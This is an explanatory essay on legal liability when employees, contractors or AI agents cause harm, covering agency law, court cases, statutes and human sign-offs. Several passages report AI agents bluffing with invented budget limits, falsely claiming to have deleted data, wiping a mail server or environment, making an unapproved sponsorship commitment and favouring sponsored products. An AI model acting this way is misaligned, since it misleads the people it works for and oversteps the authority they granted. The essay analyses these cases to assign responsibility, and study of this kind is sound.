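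Imputing knowledge to an organisation is harder when each person holds only part of it. The best-known case for combining what employees know is the First Circuit's *United States of America v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987). On 31 occasions, a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash from one branch by handing a teller several cheques, each for less than $10,000. Banks had to report cash transactions above $10,000, but the bank did not report these withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew within the scope of their jobs, so if one employee knew one part of the reporting rule and another knew a second part, the bank knew both.

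The jury acquitted the customer and two former head tellers accused of helping the bank to break the rule, but convicted the bank on all 31 remaining counts. The appeal court upheld the convictions, relying partly on the total knowledge of the bank's staff. According to LexPlug's *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.*, the court also accepted that a bank could break the law wilfully through "flagrant organizational indifference" to its duties. The case therefore gives weaker support than people sometimes suppose to the idea that the combined knowledge of innocent employees can make a company guilty.

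Later courts have been reluctant to go that far. *United States of America v. Science Applications International Corporation* (2010), a D.C. Circuit case, concerned a company that advised the US nuclear regulator on recycling radioactive material while also working for businesses with a stake in that advice. The company had certified that it had no such conflicts of interest. The government sued for breach of contract and under the False Claims Act, which penalises knowingly false requests for government money. The trial judge let the jury rely on the employees' "collective knowledge" to find that the company knew about the conflicts.

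The jury awarded $78 for the breach of contract, which didn't require proof of knowledge, and found damages of almost $2 million for the false claims, which did. The Act tripled the false-claims damages, and penalties brought the total to about $6.5 million. The appeal court threw out the false-claims judgment and ordered a new trial, because the instruction could have let the jury treat an accidental or negligent breach of contract as fraud. Crowell's *"Collective Knowledge" Rejected* (2010) quotes the court's objection to proving a guilty state of mind by "piecing together scraps of innocent knowledge". Another US appeals court had also criticised the idea and stressed what individuals knew, in an earlier decision listed in Midpage's *United States v. Science Applications International Corp.*

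A company could still be liable if a manager arranges a team so that nobody will put the facts together, because the False Claims Act counts deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth as knowledge. Without someone like that, a company whose team members each held one harmless piece of the facts probably did not have knowledge under this statute.

Suppose that in the double-refund case a support worker hears in week three from a customer who was paid twice, and an accountant notices in week four that refunds are unusually high. If those facts matter to their jobs, the company has notice of each one separately. That probably doesn't mean the company knew the refund rule was broken. But it may have been careless not to connect the two reports, and a court might then refuse to make anyone else pay for refunds that went out after the company should have acted.

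### Paying the victim and sharing the loss

Who must pay the injured person is a separate question from who finally bears the cost. In England, when two companies are liable for the same damage, the victim can generally recover the full amount from either. The company that pays can then claim a contribution from the other, and the court sets a fair share based on each company's responsibility. US rules vary by state. Some states limit each defendant's liability to its own share, so the victim may not recover the full amount if one defendant has no money.

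The Catholic school case shows the two steps separately. The school's managers no longer disputed that they were vicariously liable to the 170 men. The men were content to claim from them and took no part in the appeal. The remaining dispute was whether the Institute should bear some of the cost, which would benefit the managers.

Companies can also agree in advance how to divide liability between them. One firm may promise to indemnify the other (reimburse it for certain losses), or the contract may cap what either can claim. Pinsent Masons recommended considering indemnities after *Viasystems*, and an article on Mondaq advised contractors to shift the risk by contract to avoid a "nasty surprise". An indemnity only helps if the company that gave it can pay. In the nightclub case, the security firm was in liquidation by the time of the appeal.

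### Who pays for the contractor's missed fault?

In the double-refund case, unlike the dock cases, the company that borrowed the worker is also the one that lost money. It can normally ask customers to return the extra money, since it paid them by mistake, although a customer who has already spent it in good faith may have a defence. The company's loss is therefore whatever part of the €48,000 it can't get back.

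To recover that from the consultancy, the company must first show that the contractor was careless. Missing a fault does not prove carelessness, because careful reviewers miss faults too. The company's case would be stronger if a competent reviewer of payment code would have checked what happens when two retries run at the same time.

The company would then probably rely on its contract with the consultancy. Courts in England and the US often refuse to award negligence damages for a purely financial loss, with no injury or damaged property, unless the parties had a special relationship. If the consultancy promised a completed code review, it sold a service, as Standard Oil sold hoisting, and is responsible for how its employee did the review. If it promised only to supply a competent reviewer to work under the company's direction, it may have kept that promise even though the reviewer made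 a mistake.

On these facts, the contractor most likely remained the consultancy's worker. The company chose which code needed a review, but nothing suggests that it controlled how the contractor did it, and the consultancy would have the heavy burden of showing that it had given up control. The consultancy is therefore more likely than the company to be liable for the contractor's carelessness, but it might not have to pay for the whole loss. The company's own on-call engineer missed the same fault, and catching it at either check would have stopped the refunds, so the consultancy would argue that the company should bear part of the loss. If no customer repaid anything and a court divided the loss equally, as in *Viasystems*, the consultancy and the company would each bear €24,000, but other splits are possible.

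Several facts could move the result.

| If it turned out that... | Then... |
|---|---|
| The company's manager told the contractor what to check and how | Both companies might answer for the contractor, or the company alone if it had taken over control completely |
| A lead at the consultancy supervised the review | The case against the consultancy becomes stronger |
| The contractor was self-employed, with other clients and insurance | There may be no employer to claim from, and the company would have to pursue the contractor |
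| The manager told the contractor to skip the payment tests | The company is at fault itself and may recover little or nothing |
| The contract capped the consultancy's liability at €10,000 | The company probably bears the rest, however the court divides the blame |

The answer would also change if the money had belonged to someone else. Suppose the company runs refunds for an online shop and the €48,000 was the shop's. The shop could probably demand the whole sum under its contract with the company, without finding out who reviewed the code or whose worker the contractor was. The company would have to pay first and then try to recover a share from the consultancy. To do that, it would need evidence of who directed the review, and the team would have broken up weeks earlier.

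## Does the law of agency cover AI agents?

Strictly speaking, the law of agency does not cover AI agents, because a legal agent has to be a person or a company. A comment in the Restatement (Third) of Agency treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. If a program malfunctions, even in a way nobody expected, its user is in the same legal position as the user of any other faulty instrument.

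Many legal scholars think this is too simple for software that interprets a goal, chooses how to pursue it and sometimes surprises everyone involved. Agency law developed to handle that kind of behaviour in people. The scholars disagree about whether its rules should also decide which company pays when an AI agent causes harm, and what the injured party has to prove.

### Does it matter that an AI agent has no intentions?

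Some legal rules depend on what a person knew or intended. In the US, a politician who sues for defamation has to show that the publisher knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the possibility that it was. If an AI agent wrote the statement and has no state of mind, the company using it might escape liability that it would have faced if an employee had written it.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose closing this loophole with objective standards, which compare conduct with what a reasonable person would have done. They argue that the law considers people's actual states of mind mainly to protect their freedom, because people who fear being sued for honest mistakes will say and do less. Since a program has no such freedom, they conclude that the people behind it should be responsible for the risks it creates, and that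 a company that replaces an employee with an AI agent should owe the same care as before. They say a person can be liable because the agent acted on her behalf, because she trained or supervised it carelessly, or because she offered it to others when she should have foreseen the harm.

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think this approach gives too much weight to the missing intentions. They argue that legal intent has never depended on what someone was actually thinking. In *Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954), a Virginia court enforced the sale of a farm although the seller said he had signed as a joke, because his words and conduct had looked serious. US statutes on electronic contracts likewise let software make a binding contract that no human has reviewed, since the decision to deploy the software supplies the intent.

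Gervais and Nay would let courts treat an AI agent's conduct as intentional for some legal purposes but not others. They list five factors: how much initiative the agent took, whether it kept pursuing its goal despite obstacles, whether its design encouraged people to rely on it, how hard its behaviour is to explain, and how risky the setting was.

The researchers also ran two experiments to see whether agents behave in ways that courts usually read as signs of intent. In the first, an agent had to build a small web service while the researchers' software introduced failures such as missing files and permission errors. Across 50 trials, the agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In the second, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences, and they regularly invented budget limits that were not in their instructions.

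The negotiation result is more useful to a court because it suggests that a company should expect some bluffing from an agent that bargains for it. The persistence result is weaker because fifty trials without a change of goal are still compatible with goal changes in up to about 6% of cases. Both experiments took place in controlled environments.

The two positions are closer than Gervais and Nay suggest. Ayres and Balkin also want courts to presume that an AI program intends the foreseeable consequences of its actions, and both pairs of authors would make humans pay. The difference matters for claims such as fraud, but it matters little for the double refunds, where the likely claim is negligence.

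Gervais and Nay argue that treating an AI agent's conduct as intentional does not in effect make the agent a legal person, because the agent gains no right to sue or own property and responsibility still ends with a human or a company. Shruti Rajagopalan makes a historical argument against personhood in a paper excerpted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026). Nonhuman legal persons, from Roman corporate bodies to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace. Making an AI agent a legal person would therefore achieve little unless an identifiable human already answered for it.

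### Who is the principal?

Even if agency law could treat an AI agent like a human one, it might not be clear whose agent it is. Cheong, Hua and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* that agency law treats each link in a chain as a relationship between one principal and one agent. But several parties shape an AI agent at once. One company trains the model, another may host it, a developer writes the standing instructions and connects the tools, and the user sets the task. The user typically has no contract with most of these companies and can't see or change much of what they did. Outsiders can also interfere, for example by hiding instructions in a document the agent reads.

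Cheong and colleagues add that AI agents cannot reliably perform the duties that a human agent owes a principal, which include loyalty, care, obedience and keeping the principal informed. One agent reset a whole mail server to delete a single email. Another told a researcher that it had deleted certain names when they were still in its session. The threat of liability can't make an AI agent more careful, because the agent has no money, reputation or freedom to lose.

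They also think vicarious liability fits AI agents badly. Courts decide whether an employee acted within the scope of employment partly by looking at human failings, such as drunkenness or a private motive, but an AI agent has no equivalent of running a personal errand.

The reliability examples are the weakest part of this argument. Better models may stop making such mistakes, and human agents also breach their duties without ceasing to be agents. The number of controllers is a more lasting problem, but courts have dealt with divided control before, as in *Viasystems*. They could in principle split the cost of an AI agent's mistake between companies in the same way, if they had evidence of who controlled what.

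That evidence is often missing. Without internal logs and the developer's instructions, it is hard to tell whether a bad output came from careless testing, a risk the company knowingly took, or a reasonable compromise between two dangers. Cheong and colleagues therefore suggest strict liability, which doesn't require proof of fault, for some kinds of harm. They would also shift the burden of proof when the defendant holds the evidence. They keep the basic idea behind vicarious liability, that the party best placed to manage a risk should bear it.

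In *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, Lee (2025) calls developers "shadow principals" because they keep a persistent and mostly hidden influence over an agent while it acts for somebody else. For example, Anthropic's changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 made customers' agents work differently although the customers had changed nothing. Lee concludes that agency law has no adequate tools for such a party, but she would adapt the law rather than abandon it.

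One reply is that a developer who gives every customer the same defaults is more like a manufacturer than a principal, and product liability already covers manufacturers. This works well for a coding fault that serves nobody's interests, but less well when the developer gains from the agent's choices. Cheong and colleagues cite a test of 23 language models, most of which recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents. An agent that does this while shopping for a customer also serves someone else, and a human agent would need the customer's informed consent to do that.

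### Does more autonomy put the risk on the user or the developer?

Gervais and Nay put the risk on the user, or on the company that deploys the agent. In agency law, a principal who delegates discretion bears the risk of how the agent uses it. A company that tells an AI agent to "negotiate the best available terms" has accepted that it may not foresee the terms. The company also usually knows more about the agent than the other party does, and the other party would face a serious risk if the company could back out by saying the AI went too far.

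In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) often reaches the opposite result. Yao sorts each harmful step by how the person and the AI agent were working together, then applies the rule for a similar relationship between people.

| How they were working | Closest human relationship | Who mainly pays |
|---|---|---|
| Tool use: the person controls every step | None; the agent is an ordinary product | The maker, if the product was defective or lacked a warning |
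| Joint planning: the person sets the goal and the agent chooses the means | A client and an independent contractor | The developer or deployer, if it let the agent take risky steps unchecked; the user shares the loss if she knowingly allowed them |
| Joint planning: the agent gives advice and the person acts on it | A professional and a specialist consultant | The professional, if she skipped the checks; the developer, if the product hid how uncertain the advice was |
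| Autonomous drift: the agent pursues a goal nobody gave it | An employee who abandons the job for private business | The developer, under strict product liability |

Yao would have courts use the agent's log to tell joint planning from drift. They would check whether a human set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals or tool calls connects the harmful step to that goal, and whether the agent had permission for the step. They would also check whether the step crossed a high-risk boundary, for instance by being irreversible or affecting outsiders, without anyone confirming it.

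One of Yao's cases shows how the two approaches differ. Sebastian Heyneman asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. Yao classes this as joint planning because the sponsorship was a way of getting to Davos, though Heyneman had not approved it. Liability could therefore fall on the developer or deployer that let the agent make large commitments without asking him. Gervais and Nay would first ask whether Heyneman had given the organisers good reason to think that the agent could make such a deal. If he had, he would probably be bound by it.

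Both results could hold in that case, since the organisers might enforce the deal against Heyneman and he might then claim from the developer. The conflict is sharper when an agent injures a stranger, because the stranger should sue a different party under each approach.

Yao's comparison with independent contractors is also incomplete, because the usual rule for them relies on the contractor being a separate business that can pay. An AI agent can't pay, so Yao would make the developer or deployer pay instead. This may be sensible policy, but it doesn't follow from contractor law. It may also change little for a company that deploys its own agents, because that company is both user and deployer. One weakness of Gervais and Nay's rule is that it can make the user pay for a risk that only the developer could have found or fixed.

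### Preventing the harm by design

Agency law can also help people design safer agents. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) considers a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction leaves open whether the agent can use any website, when it must ask for approval, and whether it can hand work to other agents. Agency law and economics are good at exposing these questions because they are familiar ones about human agents.

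Kolt is less confident that the familiar solutions of incentives, monitoring and penalties will work on agents that act at great speed and scale and make decisions people cannot interpret. Kolt therefore calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to make agents' activities visible and to support liability when they cause harm.

Desai and Riedl are more optimistic. They reject applying agency law directly to software and instead use it to specify harms that engineers should prevent. AI agents often act through APIs, the interfaces one program uses to request a service from another, so the service can refuse a request. Desai and Riedl would also train AI agents to respect duties of loyalty, which they say current computer science lacks, and would give users explanations that help them prevent or reverse mistakes.

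In the double-refund case, a payment service could have capped the total refund on each order at the price the customer paid. If the first refund returned the full price, the cap would have blocked the second, whatever code the sub-agents wrote. A safeguard like this is more dependable than asking an agent to be careful. But design doesn't determine who pays when a fault gets through. A missing safeguard then becomes evidence of carelessness, and the company and its suppliers may argue about whose job it was to add one.

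### What courts have decided

Courts have decided few cases about AI agents, and the best-known decision concerned a chatbot that only answered questions. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the reduction within 90 days. According to another page of the airline's website, passengers could not claim it after travelling.

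Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, thought this argument in effect treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. It held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt received about C$812, including interest and fees.

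The decision supports the view that a company can't use its software's independence as an excuse. However, it doesn't bind other courts, and the tribunal didn't need to decide whether the chatbot was a legal agent or how to divide the loss between Air Canada and a supplier.

*Mobley v. Workday*, a case in a federal court in San Francisco, does concern a supplier. Derek Mobley says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's screening software and that all of them rejected him. He and other applicants claim the software discriminates. Workday says the claims are false and that its tools do not make hiring decisions.

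In July 2024 the court let the main claims proceed on the theory that Workday was its customers' agent (Cooley, *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers' Potential Employment Discrimination Liability*, 2024). US discrimination statutes cover an employer's agents as well as the employer. Because the alleged agent was Workday the company rather than its software, the judge did not have to decide whether a program could be an agent.

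O'Hagan's *Can AI Discriminate?* reports that before the ruling, Judge Rita Lin asked the lawyers about a gap in Workday's position. She asked whether anyone would be liable if a vendor knew that its tool deliberately excluded graduates of historically black colleges but the employer did not know.

Strydom (2026), in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, explains how the court distinguished an employer's agent from the maker of a tool the employer uses. An employer that uses a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40 has made that decision itself, and the spreadsheet's maker is not its agent. Workday was different because, according to the applicants, its software rejected some candidates and recommended others, as a recruiter traditionally would. In May 2025 the court let applicants aged 40 and over pursue the age claim together. It limited the group to people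 whose applications went through AI features that an employer had switched on.

In December 2026 the case was at an early stage, and the applicants had not yet proved discrimination. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June Lin refused to dismiss most of the applicants' new claims. She also held that California's discrimination law could apply to applicants outside the state, because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters in California. The court will hear arguments on a full class action on 9 March 2027.

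The applicants have already had trouble getting evidence. The court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' data on applicants, because the data is in separate accounts that Workday can't freely access under its contracts. Workday can also withhold its bias tests of one tool, because its lawyers used them to give legal advice. So even where a vendor can be liable in principle, an injured person may struggle to show what its software did.

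### What legislatures have changed

California's statute AB 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, addresses the excuse that Air Canada tried. Yao notes that defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system can no longer rely on the system's autonomy as a defence in itself. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, that they could not have foreseen it, or that someone else was at fault. The statute therefore makes it harder for all the companies involved to escape liability at once, but it doesn't determine which of them is liable.

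The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, goes further but for a narrower group of claimants. It makes manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products, which include software such as AI systems. Cheong and colleagues cite it as an example of combining strict liability with presumptions that help people who lack information.

The directive makes it easier for claimants to prove their case. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and must protect trade secrets. It presumes that the product was defective if the manufacturer doesn't comply with the order, if the product broke mandatory safety rules, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively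 difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to put these rules into national law, and the rules cover only products that come onto the market after that date. The 1985 directive still governs older products.

Only individuals can claim under the new directive. It covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and loss of data that isn't used for professional purposes. A person whose AI agent misconfigured her boiler and started a fire might be able to claim, but a company that paid too many refunds would not. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make fault-based claims over AI easier but withdrew it in 2025. Businesses therefore still depend mainly on contracts and national law.

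### Who pays for the two sub-agents' retries?

None of these approaches makes the sub-agents or the orchestrator pay. Under the rule that makes a human agent responsible for a subagent, whichever company is responsible for the orchestrator would have to pay, because the orchestrator can't.

If we leave aside the contractor's consultancy and assume that one vendor supplied both the model and the agent software, the candidates are that vendor and the company that ran the agents. The company has already lost the money, so the dispute is about whether it can recover any of it from the vendor.

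| Approach | Who probably bears the loss | Evidence that could change the result |
|---|---|---|
| Ayres and Balkin | The company, as the agents' principal | A reasonable safer design that the vendor failed to use, such as a check for duplicate retries |
| Gervais and Nay | The company, because it delegated the discretion | Signs that the vendor's training or design choices contributed to the fault |
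| Cheong and colleagues | Whichever company could better manage the risk | Records of what each company controlled; gaps could count against the company that should hold them |
| Lee | Open, but the vendor's influence counts | The vendor's hidden instructions, default settings and updates |
| Yao | Mostly the company | A log showing what the engineer could see when approving the release |

Yao's framework often favours users, so its result here needs some explanation. The manager set the goal, and a retry is an ordinary way to make sure refunds arrive. Assuming the sub-agents had permission to write the code, this was joint planning and not drift. The release crossed a high-risk boundary because it affected customers' payments, but the engineer confirmed it, so the vendor can say its product left the risky decision to a person. If the approval screen did not show that there were two retries,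 the company can reply that the engineer never had a fair chance to catch the problem.

On the known facts, the company would probably bear most of the loss to be divided between it and the vendor. It chose to use agents for payment code, and it could have tested how the two retries worked together. Its claim against the vendor would also be subject to the usual limits on recovering purely financial losses and to any cap in the vendor's contract. If California law applied, AB 316 would stop the vendor from blaming the sub-agents' autonomy, but the company would still have to prove its case.

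The missing logs could matter more than the choice of theory. If the company had kept a 30-day deletion setting like Claude Code's, the sub-agents' transcripts would have been deleted by week six, when the finance department found the refunds. Yao and Gervais and Nay would both let a court draw conclusions against a party that controlled the records or the system and cannot reconstruct what happened. The vendor chose the default, but the company could have changed it, so each could argue that the missing transcripts should count against the other.

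## Does a human signature settle who answers?

In the double-refund case, the vendor's best argument is that a person approved the release. Many organisations that give work to AI agents similarly expect that if a named employee has to sign before anything takes effect, that employee will answer for the result. A sign-off shows that somebody let the work go ahead. How much more it shows depends on what the signer agreed to and whether she could understand the work and say no.

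### What a sign-off can mean

An approval button usually has only one label, but a person who presses it may mean at least four different things.

| Meaning | What the signer commits to | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "I checked this" | She examined the work and found it acceptable | She didn't look, or missed something a competent check would have found |
| "I accept the risk" | She knows what might go wrong and thinks the work is worth it | Nobody told her about the risk, or it wasn't hers to accept |
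| "I am authorised to release it" | She holds the right role, and the required steps are complete | She lacked the authority, or someone skipped a step |
| "I will answer for it" | She will explain the outcome and get it put right, whoever caused it | She has left, or can't get the facts |

A person who signs may be confirming that they checked the work, authorizing its release, or agreeing to answer for it, but often not all three. A finance director who signs the annual accounts will answer for them but has not checked every invoice. A tester may check a program thoroughly but have no authority to release it.

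If the record contains only a name and a time, then after a failure everyone can interpret the signature in the way that suits them. The company can say the engineer checked the code, and the engineer can say she released it because a reviewer had already checked it. The reviewer may have been less careful because an engineer would look at the code again, in which case two signatures can give less assurance than one careful check.

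A sign-off also does little to move legal liability away from a company, which normally remains vicariously liable for an employee's careless approval.

### When a signature carries real responsibility

Licensed engineers have long had rules about what a signature requires. In the United States, state rules generally let an engineer seal plans for structures such as bridges only if she did the work herself or others did it under her "responsible charge". The model law for state licensing boards defines this as direct control and personal supervision. The National Society of Professional Engineers holds that reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design is not enough.

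The law can hold engineers responsible for work they seal because they are supposed to control that work before sealing it. In 1981, two walkways in a Kansas City hotel collapsed, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator's drawings had changed how the rods held up the walkways, and the engineering firm had approved those drawings. Missouri revoked the licences of the project engineer and of his superior, who had sealed the structural plans. A state appeal court upheld both revocations in 1988, although the superior had relied on the project engineer.

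The EU's AI Act focuses on what a human overseer needs. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires businesses that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. An agent that writes refund code would probably not count as high-risk, and neither article determines who pays for a mistake, but both are still a useful guide for other sign-offs.

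Taken together, these rules suggest four conditions for a sign-off that carries real responsibility:

- **Information.** The signer can see what will change, what might go wrong and what nobody has tested.
- **Competence.** She knows enough about the subject to recognise a problem.
- **Time.** She can examine the work before the deadline. Neither the engineers' rule nor the EU articles set a minimum, but competence is of little use to someone with two minutes to read a thousand lines of code.
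- **Power to refuse.** She can stop the work without asking the person who wants it released, and without suffering for it.

When a condition is missing, some of the responsibility moves to whoever should have provided it. A manager who allows ten minutes for a two-hour review is responsible for the hurry. But the signer is still responsible for choosing to approve the code if she knew she hadn't had time to read it and told no one.

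### Two disputes at Amazon

In early 2026, Amazon and the Financial Times publicly disagreed twice about AI tools and outages. The first disagreement was about a December 2025 interruption at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, where engineers were using Amazon's own coding agent, Kiro. Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* reproduces Amazon's full reply, and GeekWire has a later clarification from an AWS spokesperson.

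The second disagreement followed four severe incidents on Amazon's shopping site in one week of March 2026. In one of them, shoppers could not check out or see prices for about six hours. In Fortune's coverage of the dispute, *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the reported sign-off rule, and *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes the internal documents.

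| | Financial Times account | Amazon's account |
|---|---|---|
| December: what happened | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption | A brief interruption to one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of 39 regions; no customer enquiries |
| December: cause | Engineers had let the agent resolve issues without human intervention | "User error, not AI error": a misconfigured role gave an employee broader permissions than expected, which could happen with any tool |
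| December: a pattern? | At least the second disruption involving AI tools in recent months | The claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false"; it happened elsewhere in Amazon |
| March: role of AI | An internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, until someone deleted the line before a meeting | Only one incident involved AI tools, and none involved AI-written code |
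| March: senior sign-off | An executive's email said that senior engineers would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues | No such requirement exists |

The two accounts of December overlap. Amazon accepts that an AI tool was involved, although it calls this a coincidence, and its statement doesn't deny that Kiro deleted the environment. It disputes which decision was at fault. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, but the employee's permissions were too broad. On that account, whoever set up the role had in effect approved the deletion in advance, probably without having a deletion in mind. "User error" could mean a mistake by the employee who ran Kiro or by whoever configured the role. Amazon later made peer review, a check by a second person, mandatory for access to its live systems.

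The March dispute was about sign-off. Dave Treadwell, the executive who runs the technology behind Amazon's shops, reportedly wrote in an email that the meeting would introduce the approval rule. Amazon called reports of new approval requirements "false" in its own post. Both could be accurate if Treadwell proposed a rule that Amazon never adopted, but the public evidence doesn't settle it. Roytburg reports that CNBC also obtained documents in which Treadwell promised "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the site. That might mean extra signatures, or slower releases and more automated tests.

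A senior signature might not have prevented the one incident in which Amazon admits AI was involved. An engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The rule would have added a senior reviewer's name to the record, but she could also have missed the problem unless she happened to know the wiki was out of date.

### The moral crumple zone

Amazon's leaders had set a goal of 80% weekly use of Kiro, according to Engadget. A company that encourages staff to use an agent and then attributes a failure to "user error" may be right about the error, but it may also be directing attention away from its own decisions.

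*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest an automated system takes the blame for its failure, despite having had limited control over it. This protects the system's reputation.

Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generator, so the operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They believed there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the uranium core melted. The Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error".

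Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the early coverage largely ignored the people who had shaped those actions. Designers had built a control room that gave misleading information. Managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Regulators had paid too little attention to how plants maintained their valves.

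A sign-off can create a moral crumple zone in advance by placing a named person at the end of a process that other people control. The four conditions help to detect this. It is fair to question an approver who had the facts, the skill, the time and the power to refuse, even if an AI agent did all the work, but an approver who had none of these is mostly there to take the blame. Elish developed the idea from a few famous accidents, so it doesn't establish how common the pattern is. A careless approver could also use the idea as an excuse.

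### Whom people blame

Experiments suggest that people are quick to hold the human responsible when a person and an AI system fail together. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four online experiments with 1,801 people in total. Participants read about a team of two that made a mistake while processing loans at a bank. The researchers randomly chose whether the human's partner was an AI system or another person. Nothing in the story indicated which partner was at fault.

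Participants then rated responsibility from 0 to 100, where higher meant the human was more responsible. In some versions they imagined being that human, and in others they judged an employee. When both partners were people, participants rated themselves or the first employee.

| Experiment | Whom they judged | Mistake | Rating with AI partner | Rating with human partner | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
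| 1 (302 people) | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 48 | 41 | 0.24 |
| 2 (602 people) | An employee | Falsified client information | 65 | 51 | 0.71 |
| 2 | An employee | Wrong file numbers | 65 | 54 | 0.60 |
| 3 (296 people) | Themselves | Loans that clients couldn't repay | 59 | 48 | 0.52 |
| 4 (601 people) | An employee | Discriminatory lending | 64 | 55 | 0.40 |
| 4 | Themselves | Discriminatory lending | 56 | 45 | 0.46 |

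The effect size is the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the answers. Researchers often treat 0.2 as small, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. All six comparisons showed a difference in the same direction, including those in which participants had to blame themselves.

The most likely reason is that people think an AI system has less freedom to act. In the second experiment, ratings of autonomy accounted for about 5 of the 12 points by which an AI partner raised the human's responsibility. The researchers found no support for two other explanations: that AI threatens people's sense of their own worth and that people think it lacks a mind.

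Participants only imagined these situations, so they had no job or reputation to protect, and all four experiments involved bank loans. The researchers also didn't register their plans in advance, so they had more freedom to choose among analyses. The consistent results make chance an unlikely explanation, but an employee facing dismissal might be less willing to take the blame.

The way a company describes its AI systems may instead shift blame from people to the AI. *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (Kropp, Bedard and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented an AI system as an employee, managers attributed 9 percentage points less accountability for errors to individuals and 8 points more to the AI system, and they spotted 18% fewer errors. These results are compatible with the bank experiments, which compared an AI partner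 with a human partner and did not vary how the AI was described. They suggest that calling an agent a "colleague" makes a human check less effective.

*Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration*, by Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg, studies a decision that resembles a sign-off. Fifty participants each watched 16 simulated car journeys in which a person and an AI system shared the driving and arrived late. The person had information about closed roads, and the AI system had information about traffic. At some point the AI system asked whether to change drivers or carry on, and the person decided. Participants then rated how responsible the person and the AI system each were.

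The researchers tried to predict the person's rating with a formula:

responsibility = a + bE + cP + dEP

*E* is how much an observer would have expected the person to make the other choice, given what she knew. *P* is the probability that the other choice would have got them there on time. The researchers fitted the weights *a* to *d* to the participants' answers. The formula's predictions correlated at 0.83 with the average ratings of the person, where 1 is a perfect match. A simpler model, based only on how long the person had driven, reached 0.38. For the AI system, the simple model did better: it reached 0.96, while a model based on what would have happened without the AI's help reached 0.64.

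On average, people judged the AI system by how much of the driving it did, and the person by what she could have decided instead. They also held the person more responsible overall. Anyone who approves an agent's work is therefore likely to be blamed for harm it causes, because refusing would nearly always have prevented that harm.

The evidence for that last step is weaker than the correlations suggest. The researchers compared journeys that were identical except for whether the other choice would have worked. Participants rated the person 6.5 points more responsible when the other choice would have worked, but the 95% interval ran from −0.75 to 13.8 points, so the true effect could be zero. Participants also differed a lot. Driving time best predicted the ratings of 21 of the 50, while the full formula best predicted the ratings of only three.

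### How closely people look before they approve

Even an approver with plenty of power may stop paying attention. Coding agents often ask permission before they run a command or change a file, and users nearly always agree. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an approval rate of 97%. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier figure of 93% for the same tool as a sign of fatigue.

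A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 out of 100 requests are harmless, a user who reads every one will also approve 97. Claude Code's users do reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, but a rejection might only mean that the user wanted something different, so this figure doesn't measure attention to danger either.

A better test uses a request that people clearly should refuse. Anthropic hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and replaced one permission request in each session with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. They refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more requests, as one would expect if repeated approval becomes a habit. But the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose. Anthropic also published the results to explain why it was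 replacing most of these requests with an automated check.

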